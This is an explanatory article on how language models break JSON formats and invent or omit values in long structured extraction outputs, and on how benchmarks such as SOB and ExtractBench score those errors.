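# Hallucination and format drift in long structured outputs from language models

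## What structured outputs are and how they go wrong

Companies use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to turn invoices, clinical notes or financial filings into records that other software can load. Such a record is a structured output, meaning text in a fixed, machine-readable format, usually JSON (JavaScript Object Notation). Its schema specifies the fields, types and list lengths. Schemas range from four or five fields to hundreds. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from complex documents, includes a 369-field schema for the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with regulators.

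Structured outputs fail in two broad ways. The format can break, so that the receiving software cannot load the record, or the format can be valid while the content is wrong. Content errors include misread dates, invented dates, entries that do not belong, and missing entries. A program detects a broken record immediately, but a well-formed record with the wrong date can stay in a database for years because it still loads normally.

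### One token at a time

Models generate text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes in everything so far: the document, the instructions, and whatever part of the output it has already produced. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and that token joins the text for the next step. For an output of T tokens, with d for the document, i for the instructions and y1, y2 and so on for the tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

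```
P(y | d, i) = P(y1 | d, i) × P(y2 | d, i, y1) × ... × P(yT | d, i, y1, ..., yT-1)
```

So no separate step looks up a due date and drops it into a box. The digits of the date come out by the same process as the brackets around them. Nor does anything go back over the text. An early mistake stays where it is, and every later token depends on it. (Many current models generate a stretch of reasoning before they start the record, which gives them room to plan, but the record itself still comes out in order.)

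Language models learn to continue text during pre-training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a newly pre-trained model as a completion machine, which further training then steers toward following instructions.

### JSON and schemas

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines JSON with a small grammar. A simple value is a string, a number, true, false, or null. An object, in curly brackets, holds pairs of names and values. An array, in square brackets, holds an ordered list. Objects and arrays can nest, so an object may contain an array of objects. Commas go only between items, so a strict parser (the program that reads the text) will reject a list with a comma after its last item.

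A schema adds rules about which JSON will do. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, give the exact meanings:

- `required` lists the names an object must contain. It governs only the presence of the name; what the field may hold is a matter for other rules.
- `type` sets the kind of value, and can permit alternatives such as "string or null".
- `enum` gives a closed list of permitted values.
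- `minItems` and `maxItems` bound the length of an array. Without `minItems`, the minimum is zero.

A required field can still hold null if its type permits it. Null then works as an escape value that records that the information is absent. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, every field must be required, so developers represent an optional field by allowing null.

The rules can conflict. One example in the guide gives a temperature unit the type "string or null" but uses `enum` to limit its values to F and C. Under the definition that Wright and colleagues give, a value passes `enum` only if it equals something on the list. A developer who copies the pattern and runs a standard validator will find that it rejects null, so the model can't use null to leave the unit unspecified.

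A developer can apply a schema in two ways. The first is to include it in the prompt, where it becomes more text for the model to condition on. The model usually follows the schema but can still break it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) notes that an unconstrained model can produce a curly bracket at any point, even where it makes the JSON invalid. The second is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema.

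A provider enforces only the schema features it supports. Google's *Structured outputs* documentation lists both `minItems` and `maxItems` as supported. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page lists `minItems` only for values of 0 or 1 and doesn't list `maxItems` as supported. Most of Anthropic's client libraries move an unsupported limit into the field's description, so a rule the developer thought was enforced becomes an instruction in the prompt.

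### One email and seven failures

Suppose a facilities manager called Sam receives this email:

> Hi Sam, the radiator in room 12 is leaking. Please get it fixed by 9 March. Could you also order two desk lamps? Priya replaced the projector bulb yesterday, so that's sorted. Thanks, Ana

Sam's software needs a list of requests, and its schema is this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
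    "sender": {"type": "string"},
    "requests": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "maxItems": 10,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "task": {"type": "string"},
          "category": {"enum": ["repair", "purchase", "other"]},
          "due_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
        },
        "required": ["task", "category", "due_date"],
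        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["sender", "requests"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The line `"additionalProperties": false` bars any field the schema does not name. A correct output would be:

```json
{
  "sender": "Ana",
  "requests": [
    {"task": "Fix the leaking radiator in room 12",
     "category": "repair", "due_date": "9 March"},
    {"task": "Order two desk lamps",
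     "category": "purchase", "due_date": null}
  ]
}
```

The lamps have a null due date because Ana doesn't give one. The projector bulb is absent because nobody asks for anything to be done with it. If the schema had set `minItems` to 3, the third item would be a forced slot, one that nothing in the email could truthfully fill.

Small changes to this output produce each of the failures that matter for long records:

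| Failure | Change to the correct output | Parser and validator |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | A stray comma follows the lamp entry | Reject |
| Truncation | The text stops at `"category": "pur` | Reject |
| Format drift | The lamp entry has `deadline` in place of `due_date` | Reject |
| Wrong value | The radiator is due on "19 March" | Accept |
| Invented value | The lamps are due on "13 March" | Accept |
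| Grounded padding | A third entry reads "Replace the projector bulb" | Accept |
| Omission | The lamp entry is missing | Accept |

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current draft of the core standard, forbids validation rules from accepting or rejecting on the basis of anything besides the schema and the input. Ana's real email address is neither, so a validator can't check the record against it. A structured output is "valid" if it parses and meets the schema, even if every value in it is wrong.

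Format drift is a gradual departure from the required format as an output grows. A two-entry list can only hint at it, since a renamed field is more typical of a fortieth entry than a second. Some of the validator's results depend on how strict the schema is. It rejects `deadline` here because `due_date` is required and extra fields are barred. If the due date were optional and extra fields were allowed, the same entry would pass. Drift inside the values passes even under the strict schema. For example, "9 March" in early entries and "09/03" in later ones are both strings. JSON Schema has a `format` rule for dates, but Wright and colleagues leave it unchecked by default.

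The invented date also shows that a single token can decide whether an answer is right or wrong. After `"due_date":` in the lamp entry, the model assigns some probability to null and some to an opening quotation mark. Once it generates the quotation mark, it can no longer output null and has to continue with a string, which in a field with that name is likely to be a date.

### What the failures look like in practice

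Syntax errors are often simple. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models* (2025), a study of extraction from clinical notes, models wrote blood pressures such as 128/68 without quotation marks, which is neither a JSON number nor a JSON string. Models also put extra text around valid JSON. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes models that usually followed the schema but often added explanations or backticks around the result.

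Stripping such a wrapper sometimes leaves a second fault in the output, which a developer will miss if they count the unwrapped record as fixed. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which tested nine models with the schema given only in the prompt, found wrapped outputs that also had faults such as a string over its permitted length.

Parser error messages can also be misleading. In *templar* (2026), a study of templates for radiology reports, 115 of 409 raw outputs from locally run models failed strict parsing, mostly because they were truncated. In some of the other failures, the model stopped partway through a string and started the JSON again, which the parser reported as an invalid control character.

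Enforcing the schema does not prevent truncation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that an output that hits its token limit may be incomplete and fail the schema. A forgiving parser, which Bray permits, can hide this failure. If the parser drops the unfinished lamp entry and closes the open brackets, the result is a valid record with one request in it, so software that would have caught the incomplete output won't catch the missing request.

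*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gives the best broad count of content errors. Median schema compliance across 21 models working from text was 97.5%, but models that complied more than 97% of the time still got between 17% and 31% of individual values wrong.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) measured the effect of enforcing a schema during decoding as well as including it in the prompt. It tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for reference, on 995 short synthetic emails, each paired with a manually verified record of roughly five to nine values. With the schema and an example only in the prompt, 1,597 outputs failed outright, compared with 18 when the decoder also enforced the schema. Missing keys and values fell from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and extra keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

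Part of that rise probably comes from how values are counted, since an output that fails to parse has none to count, and rescuing it adds its values to the total. But the number of flawless records also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, and counting can't explain that, because rescuing broken outputs cannot spoil records that were already right. The result shows that validity can rise while accuracy falls, but these records are short, so it is not evidence about the effect of length.

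Checks beyond the schema can catch some of these errors. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* checks whether each extracted value appears in the source text and whether the numbers agree arithmetically, as an invoice's lines should with its total. Searching Ana's email for "13 March" would expose the invented date. The same check would wrongly reject "Fix the leaking radiator in room 12", a fair paraphrase. It would accept the projector bulb, which the email mentions, and it can't detect that the lamps are missing. The arithmetic check doesn't help here because the email has no numbers to add up.

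### Unfaithful and untrue

People use "hallucination" for two different faults, which Huang and colleagues separate as factuality and faithfulness. A model makes a factuality error when it gets a fact about the world wrong, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. It makes a faithfulness error when it departs from the text it was given. For example, if a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary moves it to the region's mountain ranges, the summary is unfaithful regardless of where the source actually is.

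Faithfulness and truth can differ. Suppose Ana wrote "room 12" by mistake and the leak is really in room 21. An output with "room 12" is then faithful but false. If the model outputs "room 21", perhaps because it saw an earlier complaint in training, the output is true but unfaithful. For extraction, the second output is the hallucination, because the record should contain what is in the document and Sam cannot tell a lucky correction from a guess. Hallucination in structured output therefore means content that the source document does not support.

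Huang and colleagues also describe an older division of unfaithful content into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as "19 March" does for the radiator. Extrinsic ones, such as "13 March" for the lamps, cannot be verified from the source. Ana might well want the lamps by then, but she never wrote that.

Grounded padding fits neither label well. The email supports every word about the projector bulb. Putting the bulb in a list named `requests` arguably makes a false claim that Ana asked for it, but the fault still lies in what the model selected, not in what it made up, and a search for unsupported text will miss it. It fits better under over-generation, which means returning more than the document and the request warrant, whether the surplus is copied or invented. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026), which deals with messages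 between patients and clinicians, likewise lists "format drift over long structured outputs" and hallucinated evidence passages as separate recurrent failures.

One claim about over-generation is that models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) add material to a record where smaller models stay faithful to the document. It is an open question whether this is true. If it is, the cause could be size itself or something that tends to come with it.

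## How extraction errors are scored

To find out whether larger models add more invented entries, researchers need a score that falls when a model adds them. Several common scores measure only how much of a gold answer the model reproduced, so a model can append twenty invented entries to a correct list without lowering its score. A gold answer is a reference record that people have checked, or that a benchmark's makers fixed before they wrote the document.

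### From text to paths

Scoring starts with parsing and validation, and benchmarks differ in how they treat an output that fails. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (SOB) gives an invalid output zero for content. Leaving failures out of the average inflates the scores of models that fail on difficult documents. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of six models on valid outputs alone, but only 13 of its 35 outputs were valid.

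Next the program flattens the object, which means turning the nested record into a plain list of values, each with a path that gives its location. Suppose Ana writes again to ask Sam for three repairs, and mentions in passing that Priya has replaced the projector bulb in room 9. The flattened gold answer has six paths:

```
repairs.0.task = "Fix the radiator"     repairs.0.room = "12"
repairs.1.task = "Replace the blind"    repairs.1.room = "7"
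repairs.2.task = "Unblock the sink"     repairs.2.room = "3"
```

The number in each path is the entry's position in the list, counting from zero. SOB compares values that share a path, so an entry's position decides which gold entry it has to match. Write G for the set of paths in the gold answer, P for the paths in the output, and O for the paths in both. Vertical bars mean "the number of". Four of SOB's seven measures are then:

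```
Value Accuracy     = |paths in G where both values are identical| / |G|

Faithfulness       = average of F1(p) over all paths p in G
           F1(p)   = 2 × words in common
                     / (words in gold value + words in output value)

Path Recall        = |O| / |G|

Structure Coverage = 2 × (|O|/|P|) × (|O|/|G|) / (|O|/|P| + |O|/|G|)
                   = 2|O| / (|P| + |G|)
```

Before counting words, the program lowercases both values and removes articles and punctuation. A gold path missing from the output scores zero on Value Accuracy and Faithfulness. Path Recall and Structure Coverage ignore values, so five entries with nonsense values score the same as five correct ones.

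The name "Faithfulness" is misleading because the metric measures word overlap with the gold answer and never uses the source. *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)*, a post by Interfaze, the company behind the benchmark, describes it as a check that values are grounded in the source. In one example from SOB, a meeting transcript gives a product's target market as "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". The model's answer scores 4/7, or 0.57, because two words match, even though the lower bound is invented. An answer of "United States" in place of "American" scores 0.

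### Two extra entries

Suppose a model returns Ana's three repairs in order and then adds "Replace the projector bulb" in room 9 and "Repaint the door" in room 15. The bulb repair is in the source but doesn't belong in the answer, and the door repair is invented. The output has ten paths, including all six in the gold answer, and all six values are right, so Value Accuracy, Faithfulness and Path Recall are 1. The extra entries lower only Structure Coverage, to 2 × 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.75.

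If the model puts the bulb first instead of fourth, the three repairs that were ahead of it each move down one place. The program then compares the radiator with the bulb, the blind with the radiator, and the sink with the blind. Value Accuracy falls from 1 to 0, although the output contains the same five entries.

These are the scores before SOB applies its coverage gate, a multiplier that an appendix to the paper defines. On text records the gate is 1 if Structure Coverage is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. On image and audio records it is (Structure Coverage / 0.90)², up to a maximum of 1. The gate multiplies only Value Accuracy and Faithfulness. Here is what it does to each output:

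| | Both extras last | Bulb first, door last |
|---|---|---|
| Value Accuracy before the gate | 1 | 0 |
| Path Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Structure Coverage | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value Accuracy after the gate, text | 0 | 0 |
| Value Accuracy after the gate, image or audio | 0.69 | 0 |

So padding does affect the final score, but erratically. If a list has n correct entries followed by k extra ones, and all entries have the same fields, Structure Coverage is 2n / (2n + k). On text, adding one extra entry after nine correct ones drops Value Accuracy from 1 to 0, but adding one after ten correct ones leaves it at 1. On image and audio records, a model can pad the end of a list by up to 22% without lowering Value Accuracy. Interfaze instead describes the gate as counting missing paths as wrong, and doesn't mention extra ones. Under that description, Ana's padded list would keep its perfect score.

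### Matching entries before comparing them

Sam doesn't care what order the repairs come in, so a scorer can first match output entries to gold entries, a step called alignment. LlamaIndex, which sells document-extraction software, does this in a July 2026 benchmark also called *ExtractBench* but unrelated to Contextual AI's. The benchmark's scoring program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the fewest mismatched fields.

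With alignment, both versions of the padded output get the same result. The three repairs pair with their gold counterparts, and the bulb and the door have no match. Precision, the share of output values that are correct, is 6/10. Recall, the share of gold values that the model found, is 6/6. There are 2 excess entries.

Benchmarks often combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which here is 0.75. But if Ana had asked for five repairs and the model had returned only three of them, precision would be 1, recall 0.6, and F1 again 0.75. The same F1 can result from added items or omitted ones, and the separate precision and recall figures help distinguish the two. In LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5% on documents of more than 50 pages, so it mostly left records out. On documents of 11 to 50 pages, a commercial system called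 Extend had lower precision (77.4%) than recall (80.9%), which points to extra or duplicated records.

A count of extra entries is useful alongside precision because precision depends on the length of the list. Two extra entries reduce precision to 0.6 when three entries are correct but only to 0.98 when a hundred are, even though the same number of entries must be deleted in both cases.

Subtracting one list length from the other can give the wrong count of excess entries. If the model drops the sink and adds the bulb, the output still has three entries. The Hungarian algorithm also miscounts here because it pairs as many entries as it can. It matches the bulb with the sink, so one omission and one excess entry are scored as two wrong values. This doesn't change precision or recall, but it makes the excess count zero. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* has a language model align the entries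 and return separate lists of matched, missed and spurious items, so it can leave the sink and the bulb unpaired.

*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, combines the two approaches. It pairs items by the words they share, then has a language model mark each pair correct or incorrect. Unpaired predicted items count as incorrect.

SOB scores list items by position, citing examples such as speaker turns and timeline events, where the right item in the wrong place is an error. But it applies this rule to every list, and the paper acknowledges that this can penalize sets whose order doesn't matter.

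### Missing, null and filled

For individual fields, a scorer has to keep three states apart: the field can be missing from the output, hold null, or hold a value. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* tracks all three. In Ana's first email, the radiator was due on 9 March and the lamps had no due date, which allows these combinations:

| Gold answer | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "9 March" | field missing | Omission |
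| "9 March" | null | Omission, recorded as if the email gave no date |
| "9 March" | "19 March" | Wrong value |
| null | null | None |
| null | field missing | None in the content, but invalid if the schema requires the field |
| null | "13 March" | Hallucination |

A program that skips every field whose gold answer is null will miss the invented date for the lamps. Marking every mismatch as "wrong" doesn't distinguish that invented date from a null where the email does give a date. The two errors need opposite fixes, because one model fills too many fields and the other too few.

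LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* treats a missing field as null and gives credit for a correct null. This is fair to models that correctly leave fields blank, but it can also hide omissions. On a form where 60 of 100 fields are blank, an output of only nulls scores 60%. An invented value and an omitted one each lower precision and recall by the same amount, so the gap between precision and recall is informative only about lists.

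LLMStructBench (Tenckhoff et al.) counts null as a missing value. This is harmless in its dataset because every email contains all the required information, so null is never the right answer. For the same reason, the benchmark can't measure how often models invent a value for a field that the document leaves blank.

Even a scorer that tracks all three states compares the output with the gold answer, not with the document. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a case study on agricultural research, counts a value as hallucinated if the gold answer has nothing in that field, and treats every filled field in an unmatched record as unsupported. Its "factual rate" is the share of filled output fields whose gold counterpart is also filled. Ana's five-entry list would have a factual rate of 0.6, and the bulb and the door would lower the rate equally, although the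 email mentions the bulb and not the door. If a model made up a date for the radiator, the study's rules would class it as incorrect rather than hallucinated, because the gold answer has a date there. Distinguishing grounded padding from invention requires also checking the excess entries against the document.

### Deciding whether a value is right

Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it penalizes models that phrase a correct answer differently from the gold answer. SOB marks "First of December" wrong when the gold answer is "December 1st", and marks an ISBN wrong if the model drops the prefix "ISBN:". Normalization removes some of these false errors. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* converts common date formats to a standard one before comparing them, though the text "1,000" still doesn't match the number 1000.

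Exact matching also carries every mistake in the gold answers into the score. Cleanlab's *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* reports that many of the apparent errors in its model's outputs were errors in the gold answers, and that every public benchmark it examined was full of them. Cleanlab has an interest in this finding because it sells software that detects such errors. But SOB's own checks suggest that about 3% of its text records still contained errors after review, and its top three models on text are only half a percentage point apart, so their order means little.

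A language model acting as a judge can accept "United States" for "American", but such judges are much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in 202. They measured how often a judge with access to the consultation transcript scored the flawed note below the clean one. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip.

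Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. These were free-text notes, not JSON, and a judge that has the gold answer, as in Contextual AI's benchmark, already has a list to check against. Without a gold answer, a judge is likely to penalize a model that adds entries and overlook one that leaves them out, which would distort any comparison between a thorough model and a terse one.

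An incomplete gold answer can also make a model appear to be over-generating when it correctly includes the missing facts. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians, drawn from two public datasets. Every note differed materially from its transcript, in an average of 10.7 places in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy.

The alternative is to create the answer first and build the document from it. For its synthetic long lists, LlamaIndex generates the records, then uses code to lay them out as a PDF that resembles a real filing. The gold answer is exact however long the list gets, which makes this the most trustworthy method for very long outputs. Tenckhoff and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write the records and then an email around each one. They gave up on more deeply nested schemas because the emails often left out crucial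 values, so the dataset leans toward records that GPT-4o could handle. A document built from its answers may also contain little else, so the model has no irrelevant items to pad the list with unless someone deliberately adds them.

### What SOB found

SOB tests 21 models on Wikipedia passages, PDF pages, and recorded meetings. The models receive the pages and meetings as text transcriptions, so the results reflect extraction rather than vision or speech recognition. People wrote or edited the gold answers with help from Gemini models. The averages give more weight to complex schemas.

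| Source | Records | Average input (tokens) | Best Value Accuracy | Model | That model's valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 919 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Image | 209 | 527 | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
| Audio | 115 | 7,373 | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% |

The meeting transcripts exceeded Phi-4's input limit, so the audio results cover only 20 models. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* has since grown to 29 models, and Gemini-3.1-Pro has raised the best text score to 84.5%. The best image and audio scores have not changed.

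Invalid outputs score zero, but they account for little of the shortfall. Counting only valid outputs raises the best audio score from 23.7% to about 28%. The paper gives a range of 17% to 31% wrong values for highly compliant models, but the 31% is from GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance was only 85.8%. Without models like it, the range is 17% to 25%.

SOB attributes the drop in audio scores to longer inputs, but length can't fully explain the differences between sources, because scores are also lower on images than on text even though the image inputs are shorter. Some of the drop on audio probably comes from the scoring. Nearly all the audio schemas (98%) contain lists of objects or at least three levels of nesting, compared with 61% of the text schemas. In a list of action items from a meeting, one extra item near the top makes all the later ones count as wrong. Meetings also leave more room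 for paraphrase. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 87.4% on Faithfulness and 82.2% on Value Accuracy for text, but 46.4% and 23.7% for audio, so a large share of its "wrong" audio values overlapped with the gold answer.

The benchmark is also weak evidence about long outputs. The median schema has four or five fields. Each model could generate at most 2,048 tokens, so a record with hundreds of fields would usually hit the limit and score zero as invalid. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or set as low as the provider allowed.

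All four authors work for JigsawStack, the company behind Interfaze, and their model, Interfaze-Beta, is one of the 21 models. Interfaze's stated goal is to be "the best general model for deterministic tasks", and the announcement links to the product. Interfaze-Beta doesn't rank first in the paper, and the company has released the data and code, so others can check the scores. Still, the company chose the metrics, gates and weights used to score its own product.

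### Right values and flawless records

Many businesses can use a record only if all of it is right. Tenckhoff and colleagues therefore score individual values and whole documents separately, then average the two:

```
F1_micro  = 0.25 × F1_keys + 0.75 × F1_values
DOC_micro = (flawless outputs / tests) × (1 − failed outputs / tests)
Score     = 0.5 × F1_micro + 0.5 × DOC_micro
```

`F1_keys` counts extra field names as false positives, so unlike Value Accuracy, it falls when a model adds extra fields to the record. `F1_values` gives partial credit for strings that nearly match and a little credit for the right value in the wrong type, such as the string "42" instead of the number 42.

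With the schema and an example in the prompt, the best models, GPT-4o and Gemma3 27B, both scored 0.96 on `F1_micro` and 0.52 on `DOC_micro`. Nearly every value was right or close to it, but only about half the records had no errors. The gap was far larger for Phi3 3.8B, which scored 0.95 and 0.01 because small Phi models often failed outright with that prompt. `F1_micro` seems to leave out such failures, whereas SOB would have scored them as zero.

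The gap between the two scores also depends on the size of the record. If a model gets each value right with probability p, and errors are independent, a record of n values is flawless with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per value, the chance of a flawless record is 94% with six values and about 2.5% with 369. Real errors tend to cluster, so more records are error-free than this formula predicts. But a document-level score will usually fall as records get longer, even if accuracy per value does not.

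## Why long outputs break their format

The arithmetic that makes flawless records rarer as they grow also applies to format. It is harsher there, because a single misplaced token can make a parser reject everything. Suppose each token has a probability q of breaking the format, whatever the other tokens do. An output of T tokens is then valid with this probability:

```
P(valid) = (1 − q)^T ≈ e^(−qT)
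```

If the error rate q is 0.01%, or one token in 10,000, an 883-token output is valid about 92% of the time and a 24,400-token output about 9% of the time. The error rate would have to fall to about one token in 230,000 for the longer output to be valid 90% of the time.

The 0.01% is only an illustration, and no single q describes a real record. Most tokens, such as the digits inside a string, can't break JSON. The risk comes from the quotation marks, commas, brackets and field names, so two records of the same length can have quite different risks of breaking.

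### Copied mistakes and copied patterns

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for a model that conditions on its own output. Earlier entries in a list act as examples for later ones. Suppose Sam's list of repairs has `due_date` in its first eleven entries and, by mistake, `deadline` in the twelfth. If the model copies `deadline` into the thirteenth entry, the two most recent examples for the fourteenth are both wrong. Such copying is a plausible cause of format drift.

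Copying can also keep a record's format consistent. After forty entries with the same fields in the same order, the next field name is very easy to predict, so q may be far lower than at the start.

A strict validator rejects the record at the first `deadline`, whether or not the mistake spreads. But if it does spread, whoever repairs the record may have to fix thirty entries instead of one.

Errors can also cluster by document. Suppose half of all documents never cause a format error, and the other half cause one at a rate of 0.02% per token. The average rate is still 0.01%, and 92% of 883-token outputs are still valid. But at 24,400 tokens, about 50% are valid, compared with 9% if every document had the average rate. A developer who tests only on short records can't distinguish the two cases, so those tests are a weak basis for predicting how often long records will fail.

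### ExtractBench's 210 attempts

The two lengths above are the average sizes of gold answers for two kinds of document in Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, published in February 2026. The benchmark has 35 PDFs totaling 2,076 pages, and its gold answers contain 12,867 values. People spent 67.9 hours preparing those answers, including 56 hours on seven company filings.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received the PDF and a prompt with the schema and an instruction to return only valid JSON. Of the 210 outputs, 107 were valid.

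| Document type | PDFs | Average pages | Schema fields | Average gold answer (tokens) | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 137 | 13 | 883 | 40 of 60 |
| Research papers | 6 | 42 | 16 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 |
| Resumes | 7 | 3 | 31 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 |
| Company filings | 7 | 60 | 369 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 |

Models often broke the format when they had to write a long record, but a long source document alone did not cause this. The most informative comparison is between credit agreements, which are contracts for large loans, and research papers. The agreements are long, but the schema asks for only a few facts from each. The papers are much shorter, but their records include every citation, often more than a hundred. Anthropic's API refused all ten agreements because of a 100-page limit on PDFs. The other four models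 produced valid records in all 40 of their attempts at the agreements, but in only 7 of 24 attempts at the papers.

The 103 failures were of very different kinds:

| Failure | Outputs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 | GPT-5 (22), GPT-5.2 (14), Gemini 3 Pro (5) |
| Trailing comma | 31 | Claude Opus 4.5 (11), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8), Gemini 3 Flash (7), Gemini 3 Pro (5) |
| PDF over the page limit | 20 | Both Claude models (10 each) |
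| Truncated JSON | 9 | Gemini 3 Pro (4), Gemini 3 Flash (3), both Claude models (1 each) |
| Input too long | 2 | Both Claude models (1 each) |

Trailing commas fit the compounding explanation best. A model makes this error when it writes a comma as if another item were coming and then closes the bracket, so every closing bracket is another chance for the error. Twenty of the 31 outputs with trailing commas were company filings. This failure is the easiest to repair, since many lenient parsers ignore the extra comma. If those outputs had no other faults, a lenient parser would have raised the number of valid outputs from 107 to 138, and up to 20 of the 42 filings would have passed, compared with none under the strict parser.

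Empty responses are harder to explain by compounding errors, because they contain no text in which errors could accumulate. All 22 of GPT-5's failures were empty, and nine of them were on resumes and sports results, which average three pages. The paper suggests that models fail silently once a task passes some threshold of complexity. Alternatively, hidden reasoning may have used up the token limit before the model began writing the record. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CONTEXTECHO* when they used GPT-5 to grade responses, and solved it by raising the limit. *ExtractBench* used each API's default settings and doesn't test this explanation.

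The API rejected documents over the page limit before the model generated a token, so those failures are not evidence about the model's formatting. Excluding them raises the share of valid outputs from 51% to 56%.

### Breadth or volume

In its analysis, *ExtractBench* names schema breadth (the number of fields) as the dominant predictor of failure, but in its conclusion it names output volume.

Output length fits the results better than the number of schema fields does. Resumes have nearly twice as many fields as research papers, but their outputs were valid more often (62% against 39%). The two document types with the longest records had the lowest validity. But filings and research papers have gold answers of about the same average length, and none of the outputs for filings were valid, so the number of fields may have a separate effect.

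That last comparison is weaker than it looks because one 144-page survey accounts for most of the research average. In a separate list of token counts for each document, the survey's record takes 91,261 tokens, while the other five average about 9,400. The typical research record may therefore be much shorter than the typical filing record, in which case volume alone could explain the difference.

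The same list puts filings at about 2,900 tokens each, while the table above puts them at 24,418. The larger figure is more believable as the size of a full record. Each filing has about 1,300 values, so 2,900 tokens would allow only about two tokens per value, which isn't enough for the values and their field names.

Schemas also differ in ways other than size. The financial schema defines some groups of fields once and refers back to them, which can cause errors in small models. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from documents, found that affected models with fewer than 4 billion parameters broke the format 2–3% of the time with flat schemas and 68–69% of the time with reusable definitions. Some returned the schema itself instead of a record. The six models in *ExtractBench* are far more capable and failed differently, so reusable definitions probably didn't cause the failures on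 the filings, but counting fields can't rule it out.

Five schemas are too few to separate these explanations. The 42 failures on filings come from seven quarterly reports and a single schema, so they are closer to one observation than to 42. That schema also lowers the overall accuracy, because filings account for 84% of the fields. Only 4.6% of all fields passed, compared with 28% when filings are excluded.

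The 72.9% accuracy on valid outputs doesn't measure how well the models would have done if someone had fixed their JSON, because that sample leans toward easier documents and includes no filings. Validity fell to 77 of 210 outputs when the providers enforced the schemas.

Models also break format in tasks that don't call for long records. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested open models on reasoning questions and found that, without format enforcement, the share of validly formatted answers ranged from 36% for SmolLM3-3B to 78% for Qwen3-8B. A long record adds to the failure rate a model already has.

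### Measuring drift entry by entry

A count of valid outputs can't distinguish drift from a constant risk of error. To do that, a researcher would check each entry separately and calculate how often the first invalid entry appears at each position k:

```
h(k) = lists whose first invalid entry is number k
       / lists that reach entry k with no earlier invalid entry
```

If errors were independent and every list carried the same risk, h(k) would be flat. It would rise if the format drifted and fall if repetition made the format more stable. Few studies measure h(k) directly, and authors more often assert that drift happens. Fodeh and colleagues list drift among recurrent failures but give no rate. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, also gives no rate, but warns that models slowly change field names and nesting while repair code silently accepts the changes.

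The closest thing to a direct measurement is an experiment on where models place records. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a flat list of records and asked for the same data as nested JSON. A similar task would be taking a list of repairs, each labelled with its site, building, floor and room, and grouping them under those headings. The model doesn't need to find or infer anything, and a short program could do the task perfectly, so any error must come from organizing the output.

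With 16 records, the smaller models solved between 10 and 20 of 24 test cases. With 32 records, none solved more than 7; they still reproduced over 91% of the values, but put only 74–83% in the right place. With 48 records, no model of 8 to 12 billion parameters solved more than one case.

Gemma 4 12B reproduced 97% of the values in the 48-record cases but put only 53% where they belonged, mainly because it closed containers too early. A single early bracket can misplace many values. If a model closes the list of buildings after the first one, it writes the remaining buildings one level too high, and the JSON can still be valid. In the earlier *SortBench* (2025), which had models sort lists, the most common problem was a missing closing bracket.

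The experiment is also good evidence that fields are not misplaced independently. When a value was in the wrong place, the rest of its record had usually moved with it. Zhang and colleagues traced 6,293 records that moved whole. If fields moved independently, they would have expected about 0.06 such records.

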